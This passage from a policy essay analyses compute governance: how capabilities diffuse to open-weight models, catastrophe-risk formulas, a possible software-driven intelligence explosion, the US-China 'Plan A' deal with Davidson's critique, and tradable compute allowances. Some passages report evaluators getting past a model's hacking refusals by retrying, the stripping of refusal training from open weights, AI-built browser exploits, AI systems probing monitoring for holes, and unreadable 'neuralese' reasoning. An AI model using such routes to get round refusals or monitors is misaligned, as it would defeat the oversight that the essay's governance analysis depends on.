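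Actual prices have fallen at about that speed. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which is a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a factor of about four a year for a model at the level of GPT-4.

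Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that each actor gets a better model for the same money, including the actor who already had the best one. Here is an invented example with a danger level that costs $1 billion to reach today and costs that fall fourfold a year:

- A leading developer that spends $500 million on a run reaches the danger level in six months.
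- A company that spends $10 million reaches it in 3.3 years.
- A small group that spends $100,000 reaches it in 6.6 years.

By the time the company reaches the capability, the leader's $500 million buys what would have cost $50 billion at the start. The leader is still far ahead and has probably encountered several other new capabilities in the meantime.

This simple version assumes that each actor's spending stays constant and that everyone has the same methods. In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than other actors and increasingly keep their methods secret, and both widen the gap between leaders and others. The gap narrows when performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so no one's program can be much better than anyone else's. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling,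 because once a model can give complete and correct help with an attack, a better model adds little.

### What leaders can do with a head start

If the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities first, they also reach dangerous ones first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this gives society time to prepare before those capabilities spread to careless or malicious actors. A leader could use its model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could tighten controls on laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even near a performance ceiling, a leader could run more copies of its model for defence than an attacker could run for attack.

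The argument has several weak points, most of which Pilz and colleagues raise. Developers may not notice a dangerous ability until many people are using the model. Some abilities favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. For example, a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed. If the model itself is hard to control, its developer can't safely rely on it for defence. And a leader that slows down to make its models safe loses some of its head start.

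Even in software security, where defence ought to be easiest, a defender with a better model may find a flaw first and still help attackers by publishing the fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Firefox's developers had published security fixes but had not yet shipped them to users, and GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

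Diffusion also limits how long a pause can last. Leading developers could agree to stop when they reach a capability they consider too dangerous, but this probably works only while few actors have it. During a long pause, the access effect brings more developers to the same point, and each of them would also have to agree to stop.

### The chance that at least one actor causes a catastrophe

A simple formula shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose m actors have reached the danger level, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

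1 − (1 − p)^m

This is the formula for repeated attempts by copies of a model, with actors in place of copies. If p is 1%, an invented figure, the chance in a year is 4.9% with five actors and 39.5% with fifty. As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to m. Pilz and colleagues also warn that diffusion greatly increases the risk that someone eventually builds an uncontrollable model, even if the leaders recognise the danger and hold back.

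The formula can also be used to estimate the benefit of delay. If the number of actors starts at 5 and doubles every year, four years contain 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 actor-years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 53%. If the doubling starts a year later, there are only 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 40 actor-years, and the chance is 33%. Slowing diffusion is therefore useful even if everyone eventually reaches the danger level.

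The formula's main fault is that it assumes the actors' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods, hire from each other and train on much of the same text, so they may all be safe or unsafe for the same reason. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the usual safety methods work, in which case no actor causes a catastrophe. If they fail, each actor has a 10% chance of causing one. Each actor's overall risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.1% with five actors and 10% with fifty, where the formula gives 39.5%. Adding more actors makes almost no difference, because the total can't exceed the 10% chance that the shared methods fail. The more the danger comes from a shared technical failure, the more the formula overstates the effect of diffusion. It fits better where the danger is that somebody wants to do harm, since knowing one group's motives doesn't help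 much in predicting another's.

Actors also differ in how much risk they pose. Ten actors at 1% each give a total risk of 9.6%, less than a single actor at 20%. The first few to reach a capability are large companies with safety staff and a reputation to protect. Later ones include people with neither, so the average p probably rises as m grows. A crowded field may also push each developer to take more risks. But someone who reaches the capability three years after the leader may face defences developed in the meantime. Nobody has measured p for any actor, so the formula is useful for comparing situations but can't predict a date.

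### How long followers take to catch up

Open-weight models offer the best measure of how fast capabilities spread, because publishing a model's weights (its parameters) gives its abilities to everyone who can run it. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the record of the best closed models, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On average, one had to go back four months to find a leading closed model that was not clearly better. The lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

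Epoch AI gives two reasons the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

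AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short tasks at every level of difficulty. On the simulated network attack The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such exercises. It also says that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and that the results can't be generalized to other abilities. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

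Later estimates of the overall lag differ. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. It cited tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and on 3 December put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A forecast of nine months and a measurement of three can both be reasonable, since new rules take time to affect finished models. Most measurements in 2026 fall between three and seven months, far shorter than the 2.8 years between the leader and the company in the invented example above.

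### Less compute for the same score

Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside the index scores for some models, so readers can see how much compute it took to reach a given score. Its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the scores have margins of error of several points.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
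| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outscored it with less than a sixth of the training compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves every nine months, which would cut it to about a fifth over 21 months. The two figures are fairly close, but the requirement may be falling faster than the estimate, because DeepSeek-V3 did better than GPT-4 rather than just matching it.

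Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, doesn't fit the trend. Within six months, it scored about as well as GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, a reduction that would take more than two and a half years at one halving every nine months. It used only about one eighty-sixth as much compute as Grok 4, but Grok 4 seems to have used an unusually large amount for its score. Perhaps methods improved much faster after reasoning training arrived, or the estimate of GPT-5's compute is too high. Kimi K2.5 may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models, in which case its own training compute would not include the compute used to train them.

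Some people suspect that distillation explains much of the followers' progress. According to Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not answer Axios's request for comment.

### How many models will pass a fixed size

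The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the revoked American one of 10²⁶ are convenient cutoffs for a forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes that the world's AI compute grows about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it goes to training models for release. It divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table shows the median forecasts. The first three rows are cumulative, and the last counts only each year's new models.

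| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The number of models above any fixed size rises steeply, while the number near the frontier stays about the same. These trends show the access and performance effects in numbers of models. The first three rows are relevant if danger begins at a fixed capability, and the last row is relevant if a model is dangerous only when it outclasses the defenders' models.

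The forecast has done reasonably well so far. It estimated that 23 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. Its range for 2026 includes Epoch AI's extrapolation of around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. But the range reflects guesses about how concentrated training will be. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, at most twenty can.

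Counting models also overstates the number of actors. One developer may release five models in a year, so 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP could come from a couple of dozen developers. FLOP thresholds cause a larger error in the other direction, because they miss more and more actors as methods improve. Kimi K2.5 scored about as well as GPT-5 but used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast would not count it in any of the first three rows. The data also leave out lesser-known models, though few models near the frontier go unnoticed.

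### Published weights and the cost of using them

All of this assumes that actors have to train a model to have its abilities, but they can also download an open-weight model. If one developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the number of actors with the dangerous capability can rise from one to everyone with enough chips to run the model. Regulators then can't judge what those users can do from the size of their own training runs. Theft of the weights has a similar effect, though usually for fewer people.

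AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Publication may therefore raise p as well as m. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes open-weight models as a few months behind the best models on capability and far behind on safety. Publication also has benefits, since users can run open-weight models privately and adapt them, and safety researchers need the weights for some of their work.

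Ord replies to this worry that weights alone may not be worth much. If a model needs a great deal of inference to reach a high level of ability, whoever downloads it still has to pay for that inference, whereas if it reaches the same level through a larger training run, the developer has already paid most of the cost. Ord concludes that heavy inference would make open-weight models less useful and also less dangerous. He says the same of stolen weights, since the thief saves only the cost of training and still has to pay to run the model.

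This is right about large-scale use. A criminal who wants to run millions of copies needs the chips for them, whoever trained the model. But the costs AISI measured are low for someone who needs only a few successes. At advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Most criminals could also afford the Firefox attacks, at $1,000 each.

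Ord's argument is stronger at the edge of a model's ability. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step network attack and then stalled. A downloader who wants to go further would have to spend far more, and the model might not get there at all. This protection is temporary because the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. So the cost Ord describes reduces the harm from published weights for some months and for attacks that need volume, but it does little against a small group that needs one success.

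### When a limit on the largest run slows diffusion

A limit on the largest run binds the leaders first. Its effect on everyone else depends on where they get their capabilities.

Suppose that followers train their own models independently, that reaching the dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP with present methods, and that governments limit training runs to 10²⁶. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, a developer that can afford 10²⁶ FLOP reaches the capability in about two and a half years with or without the limit, so the limit doesn't slow diffusion to these developers. It does stop the leader from reaching the capability earlier, which is a large gain if the leader would have misused it or lost control of it. But without the limit, the leader would also have had two and a half years to prepare defences before these developers caught up. Under the limit, it reaches the capability at the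 same time as dozens of others. The limit works like the performance ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe, except that the ceiling is legal rather than natural.

The capability would spread more slowly in this case only if the limit also slowed the improvement of methods, or if governments kept lowering the limit to offset better methods.

The result is different if followers get their capabilities from the leader, by downloading its weights, stealing them, distilling its models or copying its methods. A limit on the leader then delays everyone, because the model they would have copied doesn't exist. The short lag of open-weight models makes this case more plausible than the first. Kimi K2.5 reached GPT-5's level years earlier than its compute and the usual rate of improvement in methods would have allowed, so independent progress at that rate can't be the whole explanation. The value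 of a limit to anyone worried about diffusion depends mostly on how much of the remaining progress came from the leaders, which is uncertain.

In other cases the limit does not slow the spread of a dangerous capability. If a dangerous model's weights are already public, a limit on future training cannot recall them. If a model can become dangerous with less compute than the limit allows, developers can train one legally. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so even a limit as low as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would have allowed it. A developer can also improve a model it already has. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. If a law counted each round of further training as a separate run, a developer could do several rounds that each stay within the limit.

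Restricting the followers' chips or their access to the leaders' outputs would slow diffusion more directly. Tom's Hardware cites those two obstacles as the reasons China's lag may grow. Both restrictions would work even if the leaders' training runs kept growing, but neither helps once someone publishes a model's weights.

If the danger comes from dangerous capabilities spreading to more actors, risk depends on how many actors have trained or obtained a model with those capabilities and on how likely each is to cause a catastrophe.

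## Research compute and the total stock of chips

Chips can add to the risk even if nobody starts a record training run, runs millions of copies for customers or publishes a dangerous model. AI companies also use chips for research, and the methods they find make later models better for the same compute. Once AI systems can do that research themselves, a large stock of chips could make progress very fast, even if those chips were previously used to serve customers.

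### What AI research uses chips for

Researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method works. They train small models with and without it, compare the results, and repeat the test at a larger scale, dropping most methods along the way. They start the final run, which produces a model for release, after these experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that research took about half of the company's total compute in 2025. Half of OpenAI's stock of chips at the end of 2025, running at 40% of peak performance, could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or 43 times the estimate for Grok 4's training. Ten training runs the size of Grok 4's would use less than a quarter of this compute, and a limit on the largest run would not restrict the rest.

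Running AI systems that do research is a newer use of chips. Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI already writes huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company has fully automated its research. An AI system that does research needs chips both to run on and for its experiments. A developer can increase both uses without buying chips by reassigning some that serve its customers.

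### A software-driven intelligence explosion

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, defines an intelligence explosion as accelerating progress and a rapid rise in capabilities, which might occur once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems. In the software-driven kind, AI improves training algorithms, synthetic data and ways of using compute when a model runs. The better software makes a more capable AI, which improves the software again. AI could also design better chips, but those would have to be manufactured, while the software loop can run in existing data centers.

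Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In a simple model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

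- If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down.
- If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first one took three months, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about ten months.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from compute and software combined. These probabilities are researchers' judgments,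 and no one has observed such a feedback loop.

In the simple model, a bigger stock of chips doesn't change r, so it doesn't affect whether the loop accelerates. But it shortens every doubling by the same factor, which gives everyone else less time to notice and respond.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published AI 2040: Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which governments do what the group recommends. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan's central aim as prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper) arrives in 2040 with a deal and in 2030 without one.

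*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a deal between the United States and China. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the old ones and put them all in data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The group behind the plan thinks the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and spend years using it to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

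Governments would hold back new algorithms during this time, but the stock of chips would keep growing quickly. Kokotajlo describes the whole process as a controlled scale-up with pauses at key points, so the word "pause" fits the software much better than the hardware.

### The dry tinder arithmetic

Tom Davidson objects to this combination in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* because, if the deal breaks down, the countries start racing again with far more chips than they had when they stopped. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden buildings for studying fire.

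He bases his numbers on the plan's forecast that the world's compute will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040.

- By the start of 2033, three years at 0.7 make 2.1 orders of magnitude, or about 126 times the compute. Davidson rounds this to 100.
- By 2040, one more year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2 add 1.9 orders of magnitude, or about 79 times. He rounds this to 100 as well.
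- Each tenfold increase makes the explosion about 5 times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster.
- Two hundredfold increases make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he gives as about 600.

The arithmetic is right, and the two roundings nearly cancel because 2.1 and 1.9 add up to 4. But the growth rate for the later years is a range, so the 2040 figure could be anywhere from about 240 to about 1,600.

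The factor of 5 matters more, and it is also the least well supported. Davidson credits it to the AI Futures Project and doesn't derive it. Kokotajlo, who leads that project, gave Lawfare a lower figure a little later: ten times the compute would make research something like 3 times faster, and a hundred times the compute would make it 10 times faster. He called this a guess. Both figures correspond to speed rising as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.7 for Davidson's and 0.5 for Kokotajlo's. An exponent below 1 is to be expected, since a thousand researchers duplicate more of each other's work than a hundred do, and some steps have to wait for others. The table shows what happens to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year on the chips of 2030.

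| Gain in speed for each tenfold increase | With 100 times the chips (2033) | With 10,000 times the chips (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 25 times faster, about 15 days | 625 times faster, about 14 hours |
| About 3 times | 10 times faster, about 5 weeks | 100 times faster, under 4 days |
| 2 times (an invented low case) | 4 times faster, about 3 months | 16 times faster, about 3 weeks |

The power is uncertain enough to change the 2040 result from hours to weeks. But even in the low case, governments would have much less time than with no deal.

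The calculation uses the whole world's compute, but an explosion would happen inside one project. To correct for this, we can use the national shares in Davidson's footnotes, where the United States holds 80% of the compute before the deal and 35% in 2040, while China goes from 8% to 20%. With the factor of 5, an American project that could use all of the country's chips in 2040 would go about 350 times faster than before the deal, and a Chinese one about 1,200 times faster. So the danger depends on who could seize the chips as well as on how many exist. Davidson also counts the separate projects that could run a dangerously fast explosion, and that number would grow every year as more companies and countries got the necessary chips and software.

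### Whether research would run short of chips or time

People who doubt that a software-driven explosion is possible often say that experiments would hold it back. Better software can give a developer a million AI researchers, but if the chips can test only a thousand ideas a month, most of those researchers will be waiting. Research will then slow to the speed of the experiments, unless the researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments better or learning as much from smaller ones. The two camps disagree about whether they can. Evidence from today's human researchers may not settle the question, because no company has ever had a million researchers sharing a fixed set of chips.

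*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own forecasts up to 2030 to estimate how slower compute growth might affect AI progress. In its slowdown scenario, which the paper calls primarily illustrative, an AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

A shortage of chips for experiments is a reason to expect no explosion on today's stock, but it makes Davidson's worry more serious. As Davidson says himself, if compute limits research, then a hundred times more compute removes much of the obstacle. If someone thinks an ordinary explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, Plan A adds little risk by making it faster. But for someone who expects no explosion because of compute bottlenecks, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, the plan could cause the explosion that the bottlenecks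 would have prevented.

However, more chips can't make up for a shortage of time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if an attempt takes a week to show a result, no amount of compute will produce it sooner. Squeezing a year's research into a day would mean getting around nearly every such delay at once, with no chance to find out whether the workarounds succeed.

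Under Amdahl's law, work that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra chips can speed up research. Suppose they speed up all but 5% of a year's research. With the 2033 stock and Davidson's factor, the year's research then takes about 32 days instead of his 15. With the 2040 stock, it takes about 19 days instead of his 14 hours. The second hundredfold increase in chips would save less than two weeks. The 5% is invented, but any share much above zero has this effect, so the 600-fold figure seems much less believable than the 25-fold one.

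Another commenter there thinks that present methods won't start an explosion. Language models pick up deep new skills only when a developer trains the next model, which takes far longer than generating ideas, so training limits the speed of the whole process. In this view, today's AI matters mainly because its customers pay for the chips. A later method, arriving at a date nobody can predict, would then have a huge stock of chips to run on. This is still a reason to worry about total compute, even if the AI systems of the next few years aren't good researchers.

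### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction to address this problem, which Davidson raised when he read a draft. Each country would put the data centers it builds under the deal where the other could easily destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. American chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on American messages in the same way. If the deal collapsed, each side would lose its new chips and go back to a smaller agreed reserve.

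Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is a fail-safe and that the plan could go ahead without it, but with more risk. He expects that two countries afraid of each other's superintelligence might fire missiles at data centers anyway. Chips that are easy to destroy give them a way to do it without a full war.

Davidson doubts that it would work, for three reasons. First, he thinks inspectors probably wouldn't detect a violation soon enough. If a country secretly started an explosion 25 times faster than the original one, three days of delay would give it the equivalent of 75 days of progress at the old speed. At 625 times faster, the same delay would give it about five years. Even on Kokotajlo's lower figures, it would give the country one month of progress in 2033 and ten months in 2040. Second, the country could copy its model weights and algorithms elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centers.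 Third, it might use millions of capable AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring. Davidson suggests building safeguards into AI systems everywhere so that they refuse this work.

He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips in time, because the cheating country might have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to guard the site. Davidson would ban either country's military from going near its own data centers. The arrangement gets harder when a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centers were near the United States and others near China, neither country could stop Europe alone.

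His biggest doubt is whether a government would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence holds because neither side wants to fire first. Similarly, neither side would want to destroy the other's data centers, and a country that broke the deal would be counting on that reluctance. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American chips and lose its own, or keep its chips and race. Destroying them wouldn't help China win either, because both countries would fall back on reserves that match the old shares. China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth. The attacks would also have to destroy the factories that make the chips and the robots that could rebuild those factories, which by then would be most of the physical economy.

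Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but governments would have to trust AI with the decision to bomb, even though they made the deal because they don't trust AI.

Of the three doubts, the one about political will seems hardest to answer, because inspectors and shutdown switches can improve, while the cost of using them only grows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, concedes that if nobody prepares for the deal to break down, the extra chips could leave the world at greater risk than no slowdown at all. It reports a co-author's estimate of about a 50% chance that a slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years. If half of those failures left the chips intact, to take an invented figure, about one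 deal in four would fail that way within ten years.

### Hardware first or software first

The case for growing the stock anyway is that chips are easier to control than ideas. An algorithm can leak to a secret project, whereas inspectors can count chips and guard them. *Five counterintuitive insights* puts rough numbers on this for the most open version of the plan, in which researchers publish all their training code. It guesses that two-thirds of the progress in algorithms and data would reach covert projects, but only a tenth of the progress stored in model weights. (The post's table labels the two-thirds as "defended", though its total of 38% only comes out if that is the share that leaks.)

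Extra compute can also be used to make AI safer. Many models now reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. A model might reason more efficiently in strings of numbers that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. Governments could ban neuralese and let developers use more compute to reach the same ability without it. The post calls this paying a "safety tax". The post puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of Plan A done well, 50% after ten years of harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the plan's appeal depends on having spare compute.

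Davidson would instead have governments ban new chip factories and additions to the chip stock, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He accepts that this is probably less safe while it lasts, since developers would be tempted by methods like neuralese. He also accepts that software leaks, though developers could make leaks less useful to others by favouring algorithms that work only on very large clusters, or by designing software that runs badly on anyone else's chips. His main argument is that governments could add chips later if software growth turned out badly, whereas reversing hardware growth would require persuading people to destroy very expensive data centers.

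This is a good argument, but it applies to software as well. Once somebody publishes an algorithm that makes a dangerous model cheaper to build, nobody can take it back, so starting with software would also close off an option. A government can in principle destroy chips. Which loss is worse depends on whether the chips would ever be destroyed, and Davidson's doubts about that are the best support for his order, though he says he isn't sure which order is safer overall.

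Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement went further. One proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and guessed that in many cases this alone would buy 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this was one of about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Another reader proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make the most advanced chips, and expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years. Someone replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips gains little in a world full of compute but might gain a great deal in a world with hardly any.

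However, a larger stock makes it easier to hide compute. One Plan A author estimates that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, which would be 80,000 H100e of the stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grew a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, the hidden compute would equal half of the end-of-2025 stock. As the stock grows, inspectors would have to account for a larger fraction of the chips to rule out the same absolute amount of hidden compute.

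### Moving chips to other work

All of these plans control the number of chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes changing how chips are used instead. Its proposal responds to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they find it unclear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they want to avoid a political backlash that leads to broad bans on new data centers.

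Under this proposal, if pacing becomes necessary, governments would first set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would then get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. The company would keep its chips but use more of them to serve customers.

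If OpenAI shifted half of its research compute, about 435,000 H100e, to serving customers, its inference compute would grow by half. Research would slow by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6 if its speed depends on compute as Kokotajlo or Davidson assumes. Under the same assumptions, slowing research tenfold would require cutting its compute by a factor of 27 to 100. Those assumptions describe research that AI has already automated, so they may not fit a company that still relies on people. But they suggest that a modest reallocation would do little to slow research, even if it could steer research away from the worst projects.

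A rule about use also needs someone to check compliance. Fist and colleagues point out that most of the best information about automated research stays inside the companies. They want companies to voluntarily publish much more about how AI contributes to their research, and would reserve legal duties for things like risk management and incidents. Two federal bills from the summer of 2026 would partly address this. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain publicly how they decide to use a new model internally and to send the government confidential reports on catastrophic risks from that use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that can materially speed up or automate AI research.

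Inspectors would have trouble telling AIs doing research from customers' chatbots, as they would with synthetic training data, because both run as inference. Kokotajlo's plan deals with part of this by building two kinds of data center. Customer data centers would have slow connections between their chips, making them extremely inefficient for training, and research data centers would publish what they do. AIs doing research could still think and write programs in a customer data center, but they would have trouble testing a new training method there.

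Shifting chips from research to serving customers would spread existing AI faster, putting more copies into use and giving more actors capable models. For someone who mainly fears fraud or an engineered pathogen, the proposal moves chips from one risk to another. It also leaves the total stock of chips unchanged. A company that has agreed to use its chips for customers can turn most of them back to research as quickly as it can change its software, unless its hardware prevents it. If the rules on use hold, only the compute that goes to risky research matters.

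If those rules can fail, risk depends on the total stock of chips that someone could use for AI research, regardless of their current use.

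## When trading allowances changes the risk

Selling allowances changes only who holds the compute, so whether governments can safely let companies trade depends on whether the division of compute affects the risk. A general condition for this applies to every view described so far.

### The condition for harmless trading

Number the holders 1 to n, and call their allowances x_1, x_2 and so on. A risk function R gives the level of risk for every possible division. A holder's marginal risk is how much R rises, per unit, when that holder gets slightly more and everyone else's allowance stays the same. If holder i sells a small amount d to holder j, R falls by d times i's marginal risk and rises by d times j's:

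Change in R = d × (marginal risk of j − marginal risk of i)

If the seller's marginal risk is 2 and the buyer's is 5, selling one unit raises the risk by 3. A law that lets anyone sell to anyone is harmless only if this difference is zero for every pair of holders, whatever allowances they have. Three steps then show what R must look like:

- If the difference is always zero, no small sale changes the risk. A large sale is a series of small ones, so it doesn't change the risk either.
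- By selling to each other, holders can get from any division of a total to any other division of it.
- Every division of the same total therefore has the same risk, so R depends on the total alone.

Conversely, if risk depends only on total compute, trading allowances doesn't change the risk, because a sale never changes the total. This is true however the total affects the risk, whether doubling it doubles the risk or multiplies it by ten.

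A regulator might settle for a weaker guarantee, that no sale ever raises the risk, but this leads to the same condition. If some sale lowered the risk, the buyer could later sell the units back, and that second sale would raise it. (Emissions trading has a similar problem with pollutants whose damage depends on where a factory emits them.)

Sometimes total risk is the sum of each holder's separate risk: R = g(x_1) + g(x_2) + … + g(x_n). Trading is then harmless only if g is a straight line, meaning that an extra unit adds the same risk however many units its holder already has. If g curves upward, sales to bigger holders raise the risk. For example, if each holder's risk is the square of its allowance, five holders with 20 units each have a total risk of 5 × 400 = 2,000. If four of them each sell 10 units to the fifth, the total rises to 3,600 + 4 × 100 = 4,000. If g curves downward, sales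 to smaller holders raise the risk.

The effect of a small sale can be misleading if risk jumps at a threshold. If danger begins at 15 units, a holder with 20 can sell five without changing the number of dangerous holders, but selling a sixth takes it below the threshold. A regulator who approved each small sale by its marginal risk would see no change nearly every time. It's safer to compare the whole division of allowances before and after trading.

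### Six risk functions

The evidence for each view has its own section above. Written as functions of the allowances, the views come to six:

- Largest run. Risk rises with the biggest value of s × x among the holders, where s is the share of a holder's allowance that goes into its most heavily trained model, counting that model's ancestry.
- Inference-boosted capability. Risk rises with the highest effective compute that any holder can bring to one task. By Ord's rule, that is training compute multiplied by the 0.7th power of the inference per task, up to the point where more inference stops helping.
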